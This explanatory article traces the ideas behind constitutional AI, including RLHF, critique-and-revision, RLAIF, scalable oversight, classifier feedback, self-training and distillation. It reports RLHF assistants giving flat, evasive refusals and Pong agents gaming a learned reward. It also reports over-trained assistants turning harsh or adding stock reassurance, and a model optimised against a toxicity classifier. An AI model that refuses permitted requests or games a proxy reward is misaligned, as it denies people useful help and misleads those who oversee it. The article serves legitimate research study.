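# Precursors of Constitutional AI: Ideas for Training AI Systems on AI Feedback Before 2022

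## What constitutional AI does and which ideas it combines

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, to avoid harmful answers. People write a short list of principles in ordinary English. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to those principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. The rewritten answers and the judgements then become training data for the final assistant. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in its paper *Constitutional AI*, released on 15 December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues chose the name because a short list of principles guides the model, and to make the point that anyone who deploys a general AI system picks some principles for it, even if they stay hidden.

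Researchers had been working on automated judges, written feedback, and models that learn from their own output for years before the constitutional AI paper. To tell how much of the method they already had, we need to know exactly what it does, which is easiest to see by comparing it with the procedure it modifies.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns a higher numerical reward. Nobody can write a formula for the reward when the task is "give a good answer", so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent then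 trained to raise that network's score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The reward model gives each option a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Two weights that sum to one represent each choice. If the person picked A, the weights are 1 for A and 0 for the other option. If the person called it a tie, each weight is 0.5.

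*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) applied the procedure to a chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two responses at every turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful response. A reward model trained on comparisons like these is also called a preference model.

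The resulting assistant was often evasive. Flat refusals are easy to learn and score very well on red-team prompts. The harmlessness data did little to discourage them, because workers had marked the worse response each time, so the model could learn what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a bad request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains its objection and perhaps talks the user out of the plan. By December, they also objected that RLHF needs tens of thousands of human labels, so many that nobody can read them all and say what a model would learn from them together, and that every change of objective requires collecting new ones.

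### Answer, critique, revision

The first stage of constitutional AI starts with an assistant that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it tends to comply with whatever the user wants. In the paper's running example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a pre-written instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal in the last response. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second instruction tells the model to rewrite its response without the harmful content, and it now advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble. The researchers then drop the critique and attach the revised answer directly to the original question.

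The result has the same form as the exchange it came from, so the cycle can be repeated, and Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt. Each principle consists of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round. In another example, about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision replaces shoplifting tips with a pointer to food banks, and the second critique describes the response as perfect. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality "may be too intense for young children", presumably because the randomly drawn principle was about suitability for children, and the last revision leaves the law out. In general, the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed less.

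Models sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" addresses this by placing a few worked examples before each request. The examples are not very polished; one sample critique says that arson "should be condoned", where the writer evidently meant the opposite.

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 red-team prompts in earlier experiments, and a language model generated another 140,335 in the same style, for a total of 182,831. Four revisions per prompt produced roughly 731,000 revised answers. Bai and colleagues used the revisions from all four rounds to fine-tune a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. To keep it useful, they mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful assistant, two for each of 135,296 prompts that people had written. The fine-tuned model gives the revised kind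 of answer straight away, without a critique or a stated principle. Reinforcement learning then needs less exploration, because it can start from a model that already behaves roughly as intended.

### From AI comparisons to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model, the feedback model, compares them. Its input contains the conversation, one principle, the two answers labeled (A) and (B), and an unfinished sentence for it to complete with a letter. In the basic version, the feedback model is a plain pretrained model. This stage uses its own set of 16 principles, worded for choosing between answers. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another uses Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi as models, and several are meant to discourage answers that sound preachy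 or condescending.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the feedback model's comparison provides a probability for each option. Suppose it gives (A) a probability of 0.42 and (B) a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over irrelevant text. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.7 and 0.3, a pair known as a soft label. Soft labels fit into the loss function of Christiano and colleagues without any change, because it already accepts fractional weights, such as a half on each option when a human judges a tie. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard labels of 1 and 0. They suspect this is because the probabilities are fairly well calibrated, which means that options the model rates at 70 per cent turn out to be the better ones about 70 per cent of the time.

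Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. They used the helpful RLHF assistant for this, since it writes better reasoning than a pretrained model does. But the reasoning usually ends by naming an option, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1 even when the decision was narrow. A reward model fits a label best when its predicted probability equals the label. For a label of 0.99, it has to score the two answers ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 points, apart. For a label of 0.6, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Overconfident labels therefore stretch the reward scale, and the researchers saw the assistants learn more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40 and 60 per cent helped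 more, so they kept the narrower range, which preserves mostly the direction of each judgement and very little of its strength.

A preference model was then trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF, in which the fine-tuned model generates answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the score. The prompts included those from the first stage and close to a million additional machine-written ones. The largest models had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

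Bai and colleagues called the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer over another with an AI's. Whether this substitution is sound depends on how closely the two probabilities agree and on how the AI's biases affect the trained model.

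### What crowdworkers preferred

To compare the assistants, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each offered a response at every turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models in training. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 per cent of the time.

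Assistants trained in both stages were significantly more harmless than those trained by RLHF, including those that had learned from human labels for harm, and they lost little helpfulness. Written reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Models trained only in the first stage were more harmless than the purely helpful assistant but more harmful than the assistant trained with human harm labels, and less helpful than both. The full method also removed most of the evasiveness. The older assistant replied to a loaded question with a one-line refusal, while the new one usually explained what was wrong with the question and then discussed it.

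Part of that lead comes from a change in the test. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The rival assistant was trained on human harm labels from the earlier project, whose instructions did not include this preference and whose data probably rewarded evasion. It was therefore judged by a different standard from the one used in its training. They acknowledge this, but did not collect new harm labels under the new instruction, which would have made the comparison cleaner. A second measure, a model that predicts how harmful a conversation is on a scale from 0 to 4, shows harmfulness falling over the course of training for both the constitutional assistants and the assistant trained on human harm labels.

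Over-trained assistants became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to nearly every red-team reply, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) later compared AI labels with human ones on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue and found comparable performance, which suggests that the second stage's success was not an accident.

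### What people still supplied

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, which is roughly true for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. People made all the helpfulness comparisons, about 43 per cent of the preference model's training data. The assistant that wrote the first answers, critiques and revisions had learned to follow instructions through RLHF on human labels. People also wrote the worked examples and nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could replace the helpfulness labels too, but they left that for others to try. They chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way and thought that a wider group of people should redo the selection.

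### Six components

Constitutional AI breaks down into six components. Earlier work could contain one of them and lack the rest.

- An AI judge is a model whose verdict on a particular output goes into training. RLHF already comes near to having one, as Bai and colleagues point out, because the reward comes from a preference model and not directly from a person. But that preference model extrapolates from a large stock of human verdicts. The feedback model in constitutional AI has a principle and a handful of worked examples to go on, which is workable only if the model is good at recognising harm in the first place, and larger models were better at it.

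- Written principles are statements that the model reads at the moment it criticises or compares. Developers can also give guidelines to human labellers, but then a change in the wording means a new round of labelling by people. Here they edit a sentence and run the program again.

- Self-critique and revision produces a better answer, together with an account in words of what was wrong with the old one. A comparison only ranks answers that already exist.

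- Fine-tuning on the model's own revised answers turns a slow, prompted procedure into default behaviour. The word "own" is a little loose, since the revisions come from the helpful assistant and the training goes into a pretrained model, the kind of model from which such assistants are made.

- Turning AI comparisons into a reward model condenses a great many judgements, made under 16 different principles, into a single score that is cheap enough to compute at every step of reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues later skipped this component, took the reward straight from an off-the-shelf model and reported better results than with it.

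- Written reasoning before a judgement is the optional one. Anthropic trained assistants with it and without it.

### The problem of scalable oversight

The first motive Bai and colleagues give is "scaling supervision", which means using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently. This is part of a problem that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named scalable oversight: how to make a system respect those parts of an objective that are impractical to check often during training. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers and set aside a stray phone. Its owners care about something like how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, and nobody will do that after every training run. Simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, are always available, but the robot can satisfy them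 by hiding the mess under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few time-consuming evaluations with frequent use of a quicker substitute, such as a model that predicts the reward. RLHF uses this approach. Constitutional AI goes further by also using a model for the time-consuming evaluations of harmlessness.

The term "scalable oversight" has since acquired a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The person supervising may then be unable to judge the work at all, whereas the 2016 definition concerns work the person could judge but has too little time to check. Both definitions remain in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists cost and difficulty as separate sources of the problem, and *Comprehension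 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions.

The experiments on constitutional AI mainly address the cost of human feedback. They covered outputs that people could judge themselves, such as advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and crowdworkers graded the results. Bai and colleagues hoped that the approach would also work for systems too capable for people to check, but they attached two conditions that their experiments did not test: the supervising model's abilities have to grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and it has to stay aligned with what people intend.

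### Why the line falls at the end of 2021

Bai and colleagues cite 26 works, 15 of them dated 2022. These 15 include the paper on Sparrow, a dialogue assistant whose designers split harmlessness into separate areas; a paper on models that critique answers to help human evaluators; and the papers on chain-of-thought prompting, which the feedback model relied on. Several are Anthropic's own. The 2022 works are contemporaries of constitutional AI rather than precursors, because various groups were working out these ideas during the same months.

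Ten of the cited works date from 2017 to 2021 (one has no date). They include the original paper on learning from human comparisons, the 2018 proposals for iterated amplification and debate, and a 2021 study of whether language models take ethical advice in plain English. The reference list doesn't cover every precursor, and the end of 2021 is a rough cutoff because papers from early 2022 usually describe work done in 2021. Still, the works from before the cutoff were all public before Anthropic published its April 2022 paper on the evasive assistant that constitutional AI was meant to improve on.

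## What counts as feedback from an AI system

AI feedback is best defined narrowly, as a judgement of a particular output that comes from a model rather than a person and helps to train a model. Programs that score other programs are much older than constitutional AI. If every such score counted as AI feedback, most of reinforcement learning would be a precursor, and the term would not help identify which of Anthropic's ideas were new. Whether a system fits the narrower definition, and how closely it resembles constitutional AI, depends on the answers to three questions.

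- Does a model judge this particular output? Sometimes a model only sorts the text that another model will learn from. It then judges what people wrote, and never sees what the trained model produces.
- Where does the standard come from? People can label examples and let the judge generalise from them, a programmer can write a fixed rule, or the judge can read a text, as the feedback model in constitutional AI reads a principle.
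- Does the judgement change a model's weights, that is, its parameters? A filter that blocks a bad answer doesn't, so the model behind it will write the same answer again tomorrow.

A system counts as using AI feedback only if a model judges the output and the weights change in response. The source of the standard the model judges by determines how easily people can change what the system learns, and constitutional AI differs from earlier work mostly in this respect.

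### Boundary cases

| Judge | Does a model judge this output? | Source of the standard | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in actor-critic learning | Yes | Rewards the agent has received | Yes |
| Discriminator in a generative adversarial network | Yes | A collection of real examples | Yes |
| Rules of Go in self-play | No | A fixed rule | Yes |
| Safety filter on a chatbot | Yes | Usually human labels | No |
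| Reward model in RLHF | Yes | Human comparisons | Yes |
| Feedback model in constitutional AI | Yes | Written principles | Yes |

In actor-critic learning, one network (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. In the simplest version, the algorithm computes an advantage after every step:

advantage = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

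Here r is the reward the actor just received, V is the critic's prediction, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive advantage means the step went better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action more likely.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the history of learned evaluators of this kind through temporal-difference learning, which dates from 1988 and had its first success in backgammon. It also quotes an older observation that "predictors of primary rewards act as rewards themselves". Under a literal reading of the definition, a critic gives AI feedback, but it only predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere. If a game awards points for theft, the critic learns to predict points for theft, and nobody could use it to teach the actor anything else.

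A generative adversarial network also has two parts. The generator produces pictures, such as faces, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from photographs. The discriminator's rating of each picture is used to train the generator. This is AI feedback too, and it needs no human ratings because the source of each picture is already known. The generator is trained to produce pictures that resemble the photographs, so getting different pictures requires different photographs.

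A program that learns Go by playing against itself gets its reward from the rules. At the end of a game, a few lines of code count the score and determine the winner, without using a model's judgment. Some Go programs also train a network to predict the winner from a position, but that network is a critic, which only estimates the eventual reward. The approach works because the rules of Go define winning precisely. Lambert and colleagues point out that most reward functions imply some best possible behaviour, but models of human preferences don't.

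In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors who compared clips with a program that always picked the clip with the higher score on the task's hidden scoring function. After 1,400 of these synthetic comparisons, their simulated robots did slightly better than robots trained directly on the true score. RLAIF also uses a machine in place of the person who compares, but this program only applied a score that already existed, and learning from preferences is meant for tasks that have no such score.

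### Was RLHF already AI feedback?

The reward model is a harder case. Someone who thinks that RLHF was AI feedback all along can argue as follows:

1. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each piece of behaviour comes from the reward model and not from a person.
2. People never look at most of that behaviour.
3. The reward changes the weights of the system in training.
4. If a model's judgement of a particular output changes a model's weights, it is AI feedback.
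5. So RLHF is a form of AI feedback.

The factual premises are well supported. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for a simulated-robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, and reported that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. The reward model scored all of them. Their Atari agents used an actor-critic method and so had two learned evaluators: the reward model estimated what people would prefer, and the critic estimated how much of that estimated reward was still to come. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that "in a certain sense" RLHF had already taken a step towards scaled supervision.

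Premise 4 leaves out the tens of thousands of human labels because it doesn't specify where the standard comes from. A reward model's scores mean nothing until people have compared some outputs, and the scores can go wrong if people stop making comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what the game rewarded. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a falling rate, so that people could correct the reward model on behaviour it hadn't seen before.

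The feedback model in constitutional AI also learned from people, since people wrote the text it was pretrained on. But they didn't write it to grade an assistant's answers, and nobody has to write more of it when the principles change. Bai and colleagues compared preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that had no human labels for harm and answered a multiple-choice question instead. On 438 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, language models that wrote out their reasoning came close to the preference models, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would catch up.

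RLHF therefore meets the definition of AI feedback, although its standard comes entirely from human labels. For any early system, it is more useful to ask what its designers had to do to change the standard than whether the system counts as AI feedback.

### A norm classifier as a reward

An experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology is probably the closest early match to RLAIF. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to generate fewer descriptions of behaviour that breaks social norms, such as crime or rudeness. They used the smallest version, with 117 million parameters.

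The judge was a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Nahian and colleagues (2019) had trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's educational comic strip. Goofus always does the wrong thing and Gallant always does the right one, so every description of their behaviour is already labelled right or wrong.

Peng and colleagues first adapted GPT-2 to a collection of stories so that it would write in the same style. GPT-2 then continued sentences from the collection, and the classifier gave each continuation a label C, which was 1 if the sentence was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't. If L is the average loss per word, the quantity that ordinary training reduces, their formulas combine into

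loss = L × (1 + ρβ(1 − C))

The loss is L for an acceptable sentence and higher for an unacceptable one. ρ controls the size of the penalty, and β decreases by 0.05 with each round of training so that later corrections are smaller. The cycle then repeats with the same opening sentences, and the classifier classifies the updated model's new output.

At least three crowdworkers labelled each sentence to check the results. The table gives the percentage of continuations that broke social norms, before and after training with the classifier.

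| Stories | According to the classifier | According to people | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life (ROCstories) | 64 → 26 | 58 → 23 | 50 |
| Stock plots (*Plotto*) | 81 → 59 | 73 → 53 | 50 |
| Science fiction | 35 → 16 | 27 → 18 | 300 |

People agreed that the text had improved, although two of the tests were very small. In the largest test, on science fiction, the classifier's figure fell by more than half, while the human figure fell by less than a third. GPT-2 had improved more on the classifier's measure, which it was trained against, than on the human judgments its designers cared about.

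Peng and colleagues used a classifier to judge GPT-2's own output and updated GPT-2's weights based on its verdicts. They describe this as roughly like teaching a language model to censor itself. The feedback was cruder than in RLAIF because the classifier judged each sentence without context and gave a yes-or-no verdict instead of a soft label.

### Safety classifiers in a chatbot's training

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook, tests two ways of using a safety classifier with BlenderBot, a chatbot of 2.7 billion parameters. In the first, the classifier filters the conversation and changes the subject if the user or the chatbot writes something offensive. In the second, called "baked-in" safety, the classifier works only during training. It checks the conversations that the chatbot will learn from, and wherever it finds an offensive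 remark, a program replaces the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot then trains on the altered conversations and needs no filter afterwards.

To compare them, human judges rated replies in 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the bot. The unmodified chatbot gave an acceptable reply 55.0 per cent of the time. Baked-in training raised this to 75.6 or 78.3 per cent, depending on the classifier. Using the same two classifiers as filters raised it to 87.2 and 83.9 per cent.

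Neither method is AI feedback in the full sense. The filter judges the chatbot's own replies but doesn't change its weights. Baked-in training changes the weights, but the classifier had judged Reddit comments and other human dialogue, so the chatbot got no feedback on its own mistakes. This may be one reason why baked-in training did worse, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

The replacement replies are also extremely evasive. For example, a user who says that women belong in the home is invited to talk about Piccadilly Circus. Crowdworkers still found most of the baked-in chatbots about as engaging as the original. Bai and colleagues later acknowledged that evasiveness can be good in some contexts, but they did not want it in their own assistant.

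### An artificial conscience for game agents

Other researchers applied moral classifiers to agents in text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads what happens. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier to train agents in three small game worlds. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 commercial games from the company Infocom. In expert walkthroughs of these games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral, which shows how badly a fixed scoring rule can serve as a moral standard.

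The agent in these experiments uses GPT-2 to suggest commands and a second network to estimate Q, the reward it can expect from each command. The conscience is a language model that had learned to recognise wrongdoing from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels. It reads the command as a sentence about the speaker, such as "I steal the lamp.", and returns a score. Hendrycks and colleagues turned that score into behaviour in two ways:

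- Policy shaping subtracts 10 from Q if the score is above a threshold. This is so large a penalty that it practically bans the command.
- Reward shaping takes 0.5 off the reward whenever the agent does something that the conscience classes as immoral, and leaves the agent to learn from that.

Reward shaping is AI feedback on the agent's own behaviour. Policy shaping works more like a filter, but it also affects what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns.

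To measure harm, Hendrycks and colleagues had students annotate the games' source code and grade each immoral act from 1 to 3. The ordinary agent caused an average of 3.13 points of harm per episode. Reward shaping reduced this to 2.15 and policy shaping to 1.90. The agents completed just under 4 per cent of the games with or without a conscience, so the gain in behaviour cost almost nothing, but they also never got far. (The paper's text reports a 64 per cent reduction for policy shaping. Its tables support 39 per cent.)

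The filter again did better than the training signal. Part of the reason may be that a ban is a much stronger measure than a deduction of half a point. But the classifier's mistakes also mattered a great deal. It scored only 63.4 per cent on a hard test of common-sense morality. When the researchers replaced it with their own annotations, harm fell to 0.13 under policy shaping but only to 1.26 under reward shaping, where much of the harm remained even with faultless judgments.

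Yes-or-no judgments also worked better than probabilities, the reverse of what Anthropic found a year later. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the threshold and subtracted a penalty proportional to the classifier's score, harm rose to 2.42 and the agents made less progress. The researchers attribute this to noise in an imperfect model, whereas Anthropic's feedback model was fairly well calibrated.

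### Optimising against a classifier

A classifier that is right most of the time can still be a poor target. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* using Perspective API, a widely used tool trained on human labels to estimate whether an online comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They removed web pages with high Perspective scores from its training text, filtered its output with a separate classifier, and used a third classifier to steer its internal state during text generation. All three methods push the output towards text that a classifier rates as less toxic, although none is reinforcement learning and only the first changes the language model's weights.

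Welbl and colleagues had the model continue harmless prompts 25 times each. With the strictest training filter and the output filter together, the chance that Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, would rate at least one continuation as toxic fell from 44 per cent to 1 per cent. Human raters also found the output less toxic. But once strong measures against toxicity were in place, they disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that Perspective still gave. Of the continuations that Perspective rated as toxic after the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay".

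Once a model has stopped producing most of the text that a classifier correctly flags as toxic, the classifier's mistakes make up a growing share of what it still flags. Training the model to lower its toxicity score further then mostly teaches it to avoid harmless text that resembles toxic text. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether more optimisation would lead people to judge the output less toxic or only make the side effects worse.

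Those side effects were already considerable. The strictest training filter kept 22 per cent of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered models also predicted sentences about female actors less well than sentences about male actors, while the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Filtering worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

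Reinforcement learning optimises a score more directly than filtering does, so I expect the same trouble there, although this experiment can't show it. Lambert and colleagues list over-optimisation of the reward model among the known problems of RLHF. Constitutional AI has this problem too, since its over-trained assistants produced stock reassurance.

### A new standard meant new labels

Designers who disliked what one of these classifiers had learned needed new labelled data to correct it, because they couldn't simply give it instructions. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier transferred poorly to the everyday stories in ROCstories, where most events have little moral weight, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained another classifier. They also found that sentiment, for which plenty of labelled data exists, couldn't stand in for social norms, because the two sets of labels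 conflicted on 47 per cent of a sample of 600 sentences. Their training method worked with any classifier, including ones for sentiment and toxicity, but they note that training for another quality first requires a dataset labelled for it.

Xu and colleagues ran into the same limit when they wanted a classifier that could handle users who try to provoke a chatbot. Their existing classifiers scored about 61 on such conversations, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missed offences and false alarms. Letting a classifier label more data for its own training barely helped, with a score of 61.5. Adding 5,784 new conversations, in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots and marked each reply as safe or unsafe, raised the score to 80.8.

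Even that work covered only offensive language. They also wanted the chatbot to avoid politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, but their safety classifier flagged fewer than 10 per cent of messages on these subjects, so they built a separate topic classifier. Labelling took less work this time because they used the names of the Reddit forums where the messages had appeared, but they still had to gather a new dataset and train a new model.

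The artificial conscience was easier to change, but only because labels for another moral standard already existed. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced common-sense morality with a utilitarian standard by training on the part of ETHICS that covers how pleasant a situation is. The new conscience allowed more harm overall but less of the most serious kind. Nobody had prepared a similar alternative set of labels for social norms. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the comic strip reflected mainstream American manners. They couldn't say whether their results would hold for norms from another source, because labelled examples of normative behaviour were hard to find.

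## Self-training and distillation

When labelled examples are scarce, a model can supply the labels itself. Researchers had worked on this idea for decades before constitutional AI, mainly in two forms. In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. In distillation, one model trains to reproduce another's outputs. Both use a model's judgments in place of a person's, as constitutional AI does when its feedback model compares two answers. Most of this work classified images or sentences and did not address how an assistant should behave. But it developed much of the method for training on a model's labels, and it helps explain when a model improves through such training and when the model only copies mistakes.

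### The self-training loop

The basic loop has four steps:

1. Train a model on a small set of examples that people have labelled.
2. Use it to label a much larger set of unlabelled examples.
3. Keep the labels in which the model is confident.
4. Train again on the human labels and the kept labels together, then go back to step 2.

Self-training goes back at least to the 1960s. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. The machine converged on the best possible detector when it had a teacher. When it learned from its own output instead, it no longer converged on the optimum, but in any practical case it performed almost as well.

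Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied self-training to language. One task was to tell whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory in each of 7,538 unlabelled passages. Yarowsky began with two clue words, labelling passages that contained "life" as the living sense and those that contained "manufacturing" as the factory sense. This gave 82 examples of one sense and 106 of the other, and left 7,350 passages unlabelled. A simple classifier trained on the 188 examples and found more clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". It labelled every remaining passage for which its probability passed a threshold, then trained again on the larger set. These steps were repeated until the set of unlabelled passages stopped changing. By then, more widely useful clues such as "plant growth" had displaced the two original clue words from the top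 of the classifier's list. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests exceeded 96 per cent.

A wrong label in such a loop can cause more wrong labels, since the next classifier trains on it. Yarowsky guarded against this by also using the fact that writers rarely use one word in two senses within a document. In his hand-labelled data, a word repeated in a document had its majority sense there 99.8 per cent of the time. So if the program had marked three uses of "plant" in an article as living and a fourth as a factory, it could correct the fourth.

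Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the loop to deep neural networks in a form so simple that the steps run together. The network trains on labelled and unlabelled images at the same time. For an unlabelled image, it treats whichever class currently has the highest probability as the true label, and it works this pseudo-label out afresh at every update. Lee had no confidence filter and relied on a weight α that grows during training:

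loss = loss on human labels + α × loss on pseudo-labels

In the basic version, α, the weight on the pseudo-label loss, stays at 0 for the first 100 passes through the data, when the network's guesses are still poor, then rises to 3 by the 600th. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error rate on new digits from 21.89 to 16.15 per cent.

Lee argues that training a network on its own best guesses pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The boundaries between classes then move into regions with few examples, which helps if the examples of each class form a cluster. This training also makes the network more certain of its wrong guesses.

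### Noisy Student

By 2019, self-training could improve even models that had plenty of human labels. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) started with a teacher model, a classifier that Google had trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. For unlabelled data, they took about 300 million photographs from an internal Google collection and ignored their labels.

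The researchers first ran a small classifier on these photographs and kept only those it assigned to an ImageNet category with a confidence above 0.3. Most of the others probably showed things that have no ImageNet category. The researchers then balanced the categories at 130,000 images each, duplicating images in categories that had too few. This left 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct. The teacher labelled these with probabilities, and a larger network, the student, trained on the human labels and the teacher's labels together.

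Noisy Student training adds noise only to the student. The teacher labels a clean photograph, and the student learns to predict that label from a distorted copy, perhaps shifted or with altered contrast, while training randomly switches off parts of its network. The trained student then becomes the teacher and relabels the photographs for a new student. Accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6 per cent after one round, 88.1 after two and 88.4 after three, although the last round also used more unlabelled images for each labelled one. The same architecture reached 85.5 per cent when trained on ImageNet alone. On a set of especially difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 83.7 per cent.

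Xie and colleagues tested whether the noise mattered by using a medium-sized network as both teacher and student. The teacher scored 84.0 per cent, and its student scored 85.1 with noise and 84.3 without. When they used a hundredth as many unlabelled images, the student without noise scored 83.2, slightly below its teacher's 83.3. A student that sees exactly what the teacher saw and perfectly matches its probabilities only copies the teacher, and adding noise makes the task harder than copying.

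### Distillation and soft labels

Distillation began as a way to save computing power. An ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, usually performs better than any single member but takes a lot of computing power to run. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small model could learn to approximate a large ensemble, which they called model compression. The small model learned from the ensemble's outputs, so its training examples needed no human labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalized the approach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject, credits them with the term "knowledge distillation".

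A classifier computes a raw score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues used a version of the conversion with an adjustable temperature T:

probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

When the temperature T is 1, this is the ordinary softmax formula. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck and even less likely to mistake for a carrot. The teacher's scores for these three classes might be 10, 4 and 0.

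| Class | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.70 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.21 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The hard label records only that this is a BMW, so it treats a truck and a carrot as equally wrong. The soft label also records that the BMW looks more like a truck than a carrot, and from thousands of such labels the student learns which things resemble each other. At temperature T = 1, the truck is already about 55 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are too small to affect training much. Raising the temperature increases both, so they affect training more.

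The student trains at the same high temperature. Where true labels are available, it also learns from those, and the two parts add up to

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + w × H(true label, student at 1)

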